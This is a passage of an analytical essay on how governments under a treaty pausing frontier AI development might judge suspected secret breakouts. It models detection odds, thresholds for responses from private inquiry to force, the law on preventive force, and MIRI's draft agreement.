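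This is a good objection to treating one training run as the equivalent of a first bomb, but it is weaker when applied to a secret project under a treaty. In an open race, small steps by one country need not leave its rivals far behind, because they are advancing too. If everyone else has stopped, the same steps add up to a growing lead. But on Mazarr's gradual path that lead grows slowly, which gives other governments more time to notice and makes it less likely that a breakout would be over before anyone was sure of it.

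### Would it be over before anyone was sure?

American intelligence took about two years to identify the reactor at al-Kibar. A government that took that long to confirm an AI breakout would be too late in every case in Gan's table, but it would still have years left to act if the hidden project needed twelve years.

A longer breakout time also gives inspectors and spies more chances to find a secret project. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding it each year. A project that needs 5.74 months has about a 90% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs twelve years has about a 7% chance. If the annual chance of detection falls to 5%, the slower project's chance of finishing undetected rises to about 54%. So a long breakout time is reassuring only if someone is looking for the project and has some chance of finding it.

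A twelve-year breakout time is also reassuring only near the start of a hidden project. Evidence might first appear when the project is eleven years old, and the rival would then need only one more year. In Plan A, governments would know roughly when a hidden project would have begun, because the best opportunity to divert chips comes just before the deal. But by the late 2030s they could no longer dismiss a new suspicion on the grounds that a breakout takes more than a decade. A leader who wants to wait for proof would have to know both the breakout time and when the project began.

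This premise is therefore plausible if a treaty lets a near-equal rival keep all its computers without good inspection, but doubtful if the treaty tracks nearly all the chips. Modelling supports both conclusions, but its figures for the speed of AI research and the chances of detection are not based on experience with a treaty.

### Would leaders believe it?

The evidence about leaders comes mostly from games and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants considered how the American government should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which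 would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Those procedures include the checks that catch bad intelligence, such as the two-team review of al-Kibar, and an official who thinks only days are left may skip those checks. The exercises are the closest thing to direct evidence for this part of the argument, but they concerned the response to an AGI that already existed. They show that a belief in urgency shortens deliberation, but they don't show whether it makes people accept weaker evidence of cheating.

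Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes similar behaviour in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has been growing. However, players know from the game's premise that such AI is coming, and starting a war in the game causes no real deaths.

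The most relevant study of actual governments' incentives is more reassuring. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war might build. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and they think it is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. A country that already has AGI might attack the next one to come close, and it might have better means of doing so.

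That finding counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightened government strikes first because it is about to lose. It does not rule out a version in which a country leads when a treaty begins and then strikes because it believes its rival is secretly catching up. That country would be protecting its lead, which is at least closer to the case that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. They were studying a race, however, and a treaty could reduce the fear through inspections or increase it by giving leaders a violation to look for.

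The newsletter Import AI summed up RAND's later version of this research by saying that the race for advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It added that explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world may prepare them for it but also make them readier to attack. An analyst who publishes a breakout estimate of 5.74 months without the assumptions behind it could similarly help create the belief that, on this argument, makes war more likely.

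So far most leaders do not seem to hold that belief. Mazarr writes that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and that, by most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. But some people in Washington are preparing in case leaders change their minds. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security, has urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres. Deciding this in advance could keep leaders from accepting weaker evidence in a crisis, if they stick to the standard they set.

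Leaders under a treaty may also think differently from leaders today. Two governments probably wouldn't stop their most valuable industry unless they saw advanced AI as extremely dangerous, so leaders who sign such a treaty are more likely than today's to fear a breakout. The same fear should make them less likely to attempt one, which lowers the base rate. A commenter on Plan A disputed how much this fear would help, arguing that even two frightened governments could each gain from having AI slightly more powerful than the treaty allows, so they might set a lower limit and still exceed it.

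The nuclear record gives mixed support. Attacks are rare in Bas and Coe's data, which is evidence that a short estimate does not automatically lead to war. But in 2026, American officials defended a war on Iran with breakout claims that their own agencies' estimates did not support. Leaders who want to act can choose the shortest estimate available, and with AI they will have a much wider range to choose from.

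### Would an early response work?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage should deter states from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because each state knows its rivals would respond by sabotaging the project. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They present MAIM partly as a description of how states will behave anyway, since a great power will act if another is building something that could overpower it.

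Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would start such a war over a training run. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it, and that possibility would encourage states to race faster.

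The proposal does have an answer to the complaint about nuclear weapons. The sabotage it describes starts with covert operations to degrade a training run and escalates to physical damage. A government might consider corrupting a rival's data even if it would never consider bombing its cities. Milder sabotage makes the threat more believable, but it also makes it more tempting to act on slight evidence, since a secret cyberattack on an innocent laboratory seems to have few consequences. The laboratory's government may consider the attack more serious when it finds out.

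Mazarr also objects that nobody can say when to attack, because there is no agreed point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable, and intelligence about its progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. He and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps also places the danger in the long ambiguous period before AGI arrives. A treaty could help by defining a violation, such as training above a stated limit. Governments would then know what to look for, but they would still have to decide how sure they needed to be that they had found it.

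Formal theory gives some support to MAIM as a prediction, but little as a way to keep the peace stable. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would get the most economic growth from cooperating, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. These results depend on assumed payoffs, so they show that it is coherent to fear mutual sabotage, but not that it is likely to happen.

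MAIM was designed for rivals who race openly, using enormous data centres that satellites can see. A suspected treaty violation may offer no such target. If American intelligence believes that China has hidden 500,000 chips but does not know where, the United States has no site to strike with a missile, and it can launch a cyberattack only against a network it has identified. The case for acting before confirmation is weakest in these situations, because the location of the chips is often among the unconfirmed facts.

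In the earlier starting case, a response costs 20 and prevents a loss of 500, so the action threshold is 4%. If the accuser has only a one in twenty chance of hitting the right site, the response prevents an average loss of only 25, and the threshold rises to 80%. If attacking the wrong place makes the rival retaliate, C rises as well, and there may be no probability at which the attack is worthwhile.

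An accuser without a target could threaten sanctions until the suspect opens the hidden site. This might work against a guilty state, but an innocent one has nothing to open, which was part of Saddam Hussein's problem in 2003. The accuser could also restart its own AI development, as the leader does in Gan's model. This needs no target and can preserve the accuser's lead if it comes early enough. It is the most practical early response to a hidden project, so it is probably the one leaders would be most tempted to use on weak evidence. Gan's model cannot show how often they would use it wrongly, because it assumes that every reported violation is real.

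The remaining option is to attack the suspect's declared data centres, which are easy to find. This could stop the breakout if the suspect is secretly misusing them. But if the real project is elsewhere, the attack would destroy computers that were being used within the treaty's limits and leave the hidden ones running. It would probably also end the inspections, as the strikes on Iran's declared nuclear sites did in 2025, and the accuser would then know even less about what the suspect was hiding.

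## What a false accusation could cost an AI agreement

If a government restarts its own AI development because it suspects another country of hiding a project, and that country was complying, it ends the restraint both had agreed to and brings back the danger that made them agree. Restarting may still look like the safe choice because it kills nobody immediately. No treaty yet limits the development of frontier AI, so there are no past cases to study, and the evidence comes from nuclear inspections, proposed treaty terms and models.

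### How lost chips could look like a hidden project

An accusation could begin with a gap in the records of who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Some of these could be in a secret data centre, but chips that were resold, scrapped or badly recorded would leave the same gap.

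A treaty would reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips, but not to zero. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In its scenario, the remaining 1.5% would equal about 3 million H100s in 2029, six times as many as China's covert project uses in one branch. Bad records alone could therefore explain a gap large enough to hide several such projects.

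Satellites would settle only some of these doubts. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state accused of spreading chips over many small sites would have to open a huge number of ordinary buildings to inspection to disprove the accusation.

A strict treaty also makes accidental violations more likely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, requires governments to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary AI servers in one building would exceed that. Under the draft, governments would also assume that any unauthorised training above its limits is meant to create superintelligence, in effect treating dangerous intent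 as certain whatever the developer was trying to do.

### From an accusation to a race

Under the draft treaty, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation fails, a majority of a 15-member council can order an inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. These steps could easily clear up suspicion about a lost shipment. They would do less for a state accused of hiding chips at an unknown location, because it would have no specific site to open to inspectors. Its denial would barely lower the accuser's suspicion, since a guilty state would be expected to deny the charge too.

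The draft lets a government sabotage, seize or bomb a suspect's AI hardware if there is "credible evidence" of a violation. It defines sixteen terms but not "credible evidence". Force is supposed to be a last resort after steps such as sanctions, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A leader who believed a short breakout estimate could treat almost any suspicion as time-sensitive.

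The council reviews each attack and can penalise a government that acted wrongly, but the listed penalties do not include compensation for the victim. The draft also asks countries not to retaliate against measured attacks of this kind. A nuclear-armed government would probably not honour that promise after losing a data centre because of another country's clerical error. A wronged state would more likely stop cooperating than leave the treaty lawfully, since leaving would take a year's notice and the state would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

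The damage from a false accusation would probably start with the inspectors, because a potential attacker can use their reports to locate the computers. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening more attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

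In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran is not an example of an innocent state, but an innocent state under threat would have the same reason as Iran to keep inspectors out. A refusal that comes after threats is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than one that comes before them, though a frightened accuser may well treat it as stronger evidence.

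Once the inspectors have left, neither government can check what the other is doing in its declared data centres. The accuser restarts because it thinks its rival is cheating, and the rival restarts because it sees the accuser doing so. The original suspicion might be false, but both countries are now racing, and the accuser may take its rival's restart as proof that it was right.

Plan A is meant to make such a collapse less dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describes kill switches that would let each side destroy the computers its rival had built since the deal if the deal broke down. This would slow the race that followed, but it would also make a false accusation more damaging, because both economies would lose their newest computers. If one side really had hidden chips,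 those chips would survive.

Gan estimated the risk of catastrophe after mutual pauses of different lengths, though he did not simulate a false accusation. During a pause, both countries continue their safety research. If a false accusation ended a 36-month pause early, they would resume the race with only the safety research they had finished by then.

| When the accusation ends the pause | Chance of catastrophe | Increase over a full pause |
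|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | about 78 points |
| After 12 months | 27% | about 25 points |
| After 24 months | about 7% | about 4 points |
| It never does | 2.3% | none |

These figures come from an illustrative scenario that assumes the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other. If the other country's programme continues instead, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. The agreement then prevents much less harm, so less is lost if a false accusation ends it.

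A mistaken restart in any of the first three rows adds more than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Cheney's rule would therefore both require and forbid the restart, as in the earlier Pakistan example. The table also suggests that the standard of evidence for restarting could reasonably fall as a pause goes on. A late mistake does less harm because the safety research is further along, and Gan estimates that a cheating follower would also need less time to catch up by then.

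### How sure the accuser would have to be

Gan's model includes a game in which two governments decide whether to keep a pause or break it in secret. He gives each government a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. These values combine the chance of surviving, the share of control over the future and the cost of development. Gan assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. He notes that he had no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control, so the results are illustrative.

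In his game, every finding of cheating is true. An accuser that receives one compares 1.0 for restarting with 0.6 for waiting, and restarts. The decision changes once the finding may be wrong. Let p be the probability that the rival is really cheating, and suppose that restarting always leads to a race. Restarting is then worth 1.0 whether the accusation is true or false. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if it is not, so restarting is better when:

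1.0 > 0.6p + 2.5(1 − p)

This gives an action threshold of (2.5 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 0.6), or about 79%. The threshold is high because restarting improves the accuser's position by only 0.4 if the accusation is true, since the accuser still ends up in a dangerous race, but worsens it by 1.5 if the accusation is false.

To raise its suspicion of cheating from 1% to 79%, a government would need evidence about 370 times as likely to come from a cheat as from an innocent state. That would take six alarming monthly reports in a row, like those in the earlier breakout example. At the start of Gan's pause, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, so six reports might arrive in time. Two years later, it would need less than six months, so the sixth report would come too late.

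The threshold would be 1% only if the loss from an unanswered breakout were 100 times the loss from ending the agreement. If the loss from ending the agreement stayed at 1.5, the loss from an unanswered breakout would have to be 150, but Gan's figures put it at 1.9. On his scale, the loss in going from a successful pause to certain catastrophe is only 2.7.

### The price of near-zero tolerance

Monitoring close enough to prevent any successful breakout might let a leader avoid the dilemma, but deterring a breakout takes much less. In Gan's game, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the government that cheats, while one that the rival answers in time is worth 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. With a twelve-month response window, this requires monitoring that would produce findings about a real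 project at an average rate of about 0.032 a month, or one every 31 months.

At that level of monitoring, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to a tolerated chance β within a window of w months, the governments need at least ln(1/β)/w findings a month. For a 1% chance and a twelve-month window, that is about 0.38 findings a month.

| Aim at the start of the pause | Findings a month | Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds |
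|---|---|---|
| Make cheating unprofitable | 0.032 | 68% |
| Spend the most that either side would pay | 0.056 | about 51% |
| Stop nearly every attempt | 0.38 | 1% |

Neither government would accept more than 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that rate monitoring would cancel out everything the government gains from the agreement. The 1% standard requires about seven times as much. Meeting it would lower each country's payoff by 10.4 on Gan's scale, while the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing. By month 24 the response window is so short that the same standard would require about 0.80 findings a month, more than fourteen times the most either government would accept.

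Deterring a rival from attempting a breakout is far cheaper than making sure of catching it. A leader who wants to hold the overall chance of a successful breakout to 1% can accept less monitoring if an attempt is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will try, the governments need to reduce an attempt's chance of success only to 10%, but that still takes more than three times the affordable level of monitoring. If deterrence has cut the chance of an attempt to 1.5%, the cheapest monitoring in the table is enough.

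Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds the harm from exposed secrets. Records that show whether a laboratory broke a limit can also reveal how often it runs experiments and which sites do military work. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and leads the rival to demand more access. Better analysis can make this worse, because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from the same data. A leader who insists on near certainty might therefore get no agreement.

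False findings would weaken the agreement further. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir modelled an inspector who sometimes raises a false alarm. Gan leaves such errors out but acknowledges that they could make agreement harder. If both governments restart after any finding, and g is the chance that a false finding ends an agreement both are keeping, complying is worth 2.5 − 1.5g before monitoring costs. A higher g therefore makes cheating more tempting and gives both governments less reason to pay for monitoring.

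If g is above about 16%, no amount of monitoring in Gan's example both deters cheating and is worth paying for, even at the start of the pause. By month 18 the limit on g is below 1%, because the agreement is then barely worth its monitoring costs. If both governments expected a false accusation, a policy of restarting on any finding could therefore undo the agreement before anyone had made one.

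### What would lower the threshold

The 79% figure depends on Gan's payoffs, and there are good reasons to question them. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Assumption | Restarting pays above |
|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs | 79% |
| An unanswered breakout always ends in catastrophe | 56% |
| A race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, not 40% | 47% |
| Both of these | 33% |
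| The agreement has a 48% chance of failing anyway | 66% |
| Only one false accusation in ten ends the agreement | 27% |

The most serious objection is that an unanswered breakout could be far worse than 0.6. A hurried secret project might lose control of its AI, or the cheating state might permanently dominate everyone else. If waiting were certain to lead to catastrophe, its value would fall to −0.2 and the threshold would fall to 56%.

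Even if no finite number can represent such a disaster, a one percent rule does not follow when the response risks the same disaster. Suppose a government cares only about avoiding disaster, and considers permanent domination by its rival as bad as catastrophe. If the rival is cheating, waiting makes disaster certain. A race brings a 40% chance of catastrophe, and an even chance that the rival wins if there is no catastrophe, for a total risk of 70%. Keeping a real agreement carries a 10% risk. Racing is then safer than waiting only if the probability of cheating is above (70 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 67%, however terrible the disaster is. If the government were sure to win the race, the threshold would still be 33%, because the race itself might end in catastrophe.

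The danger of the race matters more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that international cooperation may not be necessary if the United States can keep its lead through chip export controls and very strong security for its models. A government that believed this would lose less by ending an agreement. Halving the race's risk to 20% lowers the threshold to 47%.

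But a milder race also makes the agreement less valuable. When Gan gives the game the risks of his less dangerous scenario, in which a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs for only the first few days. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to about five months. In his main scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and at first the leader would rather wait than respond even to a proven breakout. No probability of a breakout is then high enough to justify restarting, so the rival has no reason to fear detection. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable. The threat therefore works only if a race is bad enough to avoid but not so bad that nobody would start one.

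An agreement may also be less valuable because it is fragile. The blogger Dave Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis puts the deal's chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the deal has a 48% chance of ending in a race anyway, an accuser gives up less by ending it now, and the threshold falls to 66%. This probably overstates the effect, since an agreement that lasts several years before failing still gives safety researchers more time.

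The threshold changes most when we drop the assumption that restarting always leads to a permanent race. The United States and China kept dealing with each other after the Yinhe search, though the Chinese cited it for years. If governments could repair the damage after nine false accusations in ten, the average loss from a false accusation would fall from 1.5 to 0.15 and the threshold would fall to 27%. For the threshold to reach 1%, fewer than one false accusation in 370 could end the agreement. A private question might meet that standard, but a public restart of frontier AI training almost certainly would not.

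### When caution protects a cheat

A government that is too afraid of making a false accusation may never accuse a real violator. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They write that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when the violator had a great-power patron. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power.

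Gan's monitoring figures show what share of true findings an accuser could ignore as too weak and still deter cheating, assuming both governments pay for as much monitoring as they find worthwhile. The limit is about 43% at the start of the pause, about 20% after 12 months and about 3% after 18 months. If a 79% standard of proof excluded half of the true findings, a government would gain by cheating from the first day.

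This gives the accuser good reason to consider more than the immediate result of restarting. If answering a real violation also discouraged a later one, and preventing that later violation was worth another 1.0 on Gan's scale, the threshold would fall from 79% to about 52%. The extra benefit exists only if the rival expects to be safer when it complies. If the accuser also restarts against innocent states, it weakens deterrence and worsens the assurance dilemma, because the rival has less reason to believe a promise to leave complying states alone.

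Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation first. This would help if a powerful state cheated. It would also make an inspection less insulting to an innocent state, since the same rule would apply to everyone. But they leave for later work the question of how unusual a pattern must be. A sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many innocent sites, which is tolerable if a clean inspection closes the matter but dangerous if governments treat every trigger as a finding of cheating.

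### Who decides what an anomaly means

Suppose a data centre used 8% more electricity last month than its declared work should have needed. The meter might be faulty, the operator might have made a mistake on a form, or the chips might have been running forbidden training. Better instruments can narrow the possibilities, but officials still have to decide which explanation to believe, and an official who fears a breakout may see a violation where one who negotiated the treaty sees a faulty meter.

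The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than scientific findings. The two governments never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

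Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Scientists can measure how often an instrument gives a false alarm, but they cannot tell a president how many false alarms are as bad as one missed violation. Opponents of a treaty can then present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify compliance. Supporters can make the opposite mistake and explain away each anomaly because they want the treaty to survive.

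Demanding that the evidence always be clear would not solve this. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that a more ambiguous verification system can be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. In a made-up example, one system gives a clear alarm for 30% of violators and 5% of innocent states, and otherwise reports nothing. Another gives a clear alarm for 50% of violators and 1% of innocent states, but returns a puzzling result for 40% of each group. The second system is better if governments act only on the clear alarms, because puzzling results are equally common among guilty and innocent states and so are no evidence of cheating. But a leader who also treats every puzzling result as a violation would wrongly accuse 41% of innocent states.

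Daley recommends that both sides test their monitoring methods together before committing to positions, and that a panel they both trust assess the sensitive results. The panel could report how often a given type of anomaly has been caused by a faulty meter, which neither government could credibly establish alone. It would be useful only if both governments trusted it before the first serious anomaly appeared, because afterwards each would judge the panel by whether it liked the findings.

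## Which responses weak evidence can justify

Even a panel that both governments trust will often conclude that an anomaly is probably innocent but might not be. Suppose it puts the chance of cheating at 3%. That chance is far too low to justify a war but too high to ignore. These judgments are consistent because the threshold formula gives each response its own threshold.

### Seven responses and their thresholds

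The table assigns invented numbers to seven responses to a suspected violation of an AI agreement. An unanswered violation causes a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples, and the last row repeats the earlier figures for war.

| Response | Share of loss averted (e) | Harm if the suspicion is true (C) | Harm if it is false (F) | Threshold | Expected net benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
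| Private inquiry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Consultation | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 1% | 4 |
| Inspection on demand | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 1.5% | 6 |
| Public accusation | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | about 5% | −8 |
| Sanctions | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | about 8% | −25 |
| Sabotage | 0.6 | 50 | 100 | about 15% | −81 |
| Force | 0.9 | 100 | 300 | about 27% | −267 |

At a 3% probability, an inspection is the best choice, and every response from a public accusation onwards does more harm than good. The numbers are guesses, but the order of the responses is easier to defend because it depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it.

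In a private inquiry, analysts recheck shipping records, electricity use and satellite images, which they can do without the suspect finding out. If the suspicion is wrong, they have only wasted their time. In a consultation, the accuser privately asks the suspect's government to explain the anomaly. This reveals what the accuser has noticed, and perhaps how, but the accuser can drop the question if it gets a good answer. The follow-up to the 2001 briefing on al-Qaeda relied largely on steps like these.

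An inspection interrupts work at the site only until the inspectors leave, but they may also see things unrelated to the suspicion, and the host can't reverse that disclosure. The benefit can still be large, as it was at Kumchang-ri, where visitors found empty tunnels.

A public accusation requires only a press conference, but afterwards the accused government can't open a site to inspectors without seeming to give in, and the accuser can't back down without admitting a mistake. A retraction rarely repairs the damage. Lifting sanctions doesn't restore the customers that an innocent company lost while they were in force. The suspected government may also have found other suppliers by then, which makes the next round of sanctions weaker.

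Sabotage is the main threat in mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that is sabotaged by mistake can replace the broken machines, but secrecy makes the mistake hard to correct because the state can't answer an accusation nobody has made. If it discovers who was responsible, it also learns that complying did not protect it. Military force kills people and can destroy the evidence that would have shown whether the accusation was true.

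Restarting one's own AI development does not fit neatly into this sequence. Its threshold was about 79% with Gan's payoffs, although it seems as mild as an accusation.

### Following one suspicion

Each early step also produces evidence, so the government should reassess its suspicion before considering the next step. Suppose a shipment of AI chips has gone missing, and there is a 3% chance that the buyer's government is hiding them.

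| Step | Worrying result if cheating | Worrying result if innocent | Suspicion after a worrying result | Suspicion after a reassuring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | 90% | 45% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Consultation | 90% | 60% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| Inspection | 90% | 15% | 36% | 1.1% |

Each row assumes that the earlier steps gave worrying results. After the inquiry, suspicion is 5.8%, which is above the threshold for a public accusation. The government should still not make one, because an inspection has an expected net benefit of about 17, compared with only 4 for an accusation. A response has to be better than both doing nothing and the milder alternatives. The same reasoning rules out sanctions at 8.5%.

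If the inspection also goes badly, perhaps because the host keeps inspectors out of one building, suspicion rises to 36%. That is above the 27% threshold for force, but sanctions remain the better choice, with an expected net benefit of about 142, compared with 93 for force. Force becomes the best option only when suspicion exceeds about 44%. Between nuclear powers, it might never be the best option, since a war could easily do more harm than the violation.

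Out of 1,000 suspicions that start at 3%, 30 are correct. If the government follows the whole sequence, it imposes sanctions on about 22 of the 30 cheating states and 39 of the 970 innocent ones. Imposing sanctions at once would punish all 970 innocent states. The other eight cheating states escape sanctions because they pass one of the checks, so a reassuring result is a reason to stop escalating while continuing to monitor the state.

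### The law on using force against a state that might have weapons

Governments can ask questions without special permission, and international law leaves them wide freedom over whom they trade with. But the UN Charter prohibits force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence can ever justify attacking a state that only might have a forbidden weapon.

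Matthew Waxman, a Columbia University law professor who had worked on security policy in the American government, argues in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* (2009) that weak evidence can justify force in rare cases. He expects the hardest crises to depend on evidence that reasonable people interpret differently and that nobody can resolve with high certainty.

Waxman proposes "reasonable necessity", a narrow exception to the Security Council's authority over the use of force against such a state. It would let a state act without the Council's approval if its assessment of the danger met an objective standard. He rejects both the traditional view, in which only the Council may authorise force unless a specific attack is imminent, and the "unilateralist" view, which gives each state a broader right to strike first. His standard must specify how much certainty is reasonable,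 and Waxman argues that any answer reflects a policy choice about how to balance the risks, a choice the threshold formula makes explicit.

In *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence* (2012), Waxman contrasts two American presentations to the Security Council. In 1962, Adlai Stevenson showed indisputable photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Four decades later, Colin Powell presented circumstantial evidence about Iraq. Waxman thinks future cases will look more like Powell's. This forecast is realistic, but it poses a problem for his argument because Powell's conclusion was wrong. Waxman also departs from Cheney's rule by arguing that having or seeking a weapon is not enough to justify force, because the suspect's intentions also matter.

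The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell defended a much stricter position before the Iraq war in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* (2002). She argues that a state may use force before it is struck only if it has clear and convincing evidence that an attack is under way or, after a first attack, that more are coming. Possessing a weapon, even a nuclear one, is not an armed attack, and threats that don't meet her standard are a matter for the Security Council. She notes that the Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, and that the American ambassador faulted Israel for not exhausting peaceful alternatives.

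The two lawyers disagree about what the evidence must show. Under O'Connell's rule, a government may not strike even if it is certain its rival has a weapon, while Waxman's lets a well-founded but uncertain belief about the weapon contribute to the case for striking. Her rule is harder to abuse, but it may require a government to wait until it can no longer respond. His allows an earlier response, but the attacker will usually be the first to judge whether its own evidence is good enough. O'Connell cites the 1967 Arab-Israeli war as a warning, because Israel said it had convincing intelligence of an Egyptian attack and, in her view, did not.

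*Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* argues for one explicit and consistent standard of evidence for self-defence claims. Such a standard would at least make these claims easier to check afterwards. Inspections could still have a lower threshold, because the standard would apply only to the use of force.

Neither position supports an attack at 3%. O'Connell's position rules one out whatever the probability of a hidden weapon, and it is hard to see how a 3% chance could establish necessity under an objective standard. In a dispute between the United States and China, the traditional view amounts to a complete ban, because either country can veto a Security Council resolution.

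### How MIRI's draft agreement handles a suspected violation

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement through its Technical Governance Team in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country, so self-defence may require pre-emptive action. On O'Connell's reading, however, training an AI system is not an armed attack, and a state that never signed the agreement could fairly call such action illegal.

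The draft resembles the treaty text discussed earlier and has the same deadlines for answering a complaint. The main difference is that an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, decides whether a violation has occurred. A technical body supports the council by tracking chips and monitoring declared data centres. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

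Any party with credible information can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting government must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. As soon as security permits, a country that takes Protective Actions must publicly identify its targets and state what would make it stop.

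This sequence has a serious flaw when the suspect is China or the United States, the two council members. Either could veto an inspection of its own site or a finding that it had cheated. But neither can veto an attack in advance, because the draft lets any party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without the council's approval, and an attacker on the council could later block a finding that it had acted wrongly. The draft therefore makes the less harmful, informative steps easy to obstruct and leaves the most destructive one open. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

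The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, has a better rule. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. With only two governments on the council, each could instead have the right to demand some of the 20 yearly inspections without the other's consent. Refusing one would then break a specific promise, which is stronger evidence than a veto the rules allow.

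One response in the draft suits weak evidence very well. If the technical body can't tell whether a declared data centre is complying, the operator must switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. An innocent operator loses some working time and can then switch them back on. A government could veto this too, but vetoing a temporary shutdown would be harder to defend than vetoing a punishment.

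### Keeping the decision from becoming urgent

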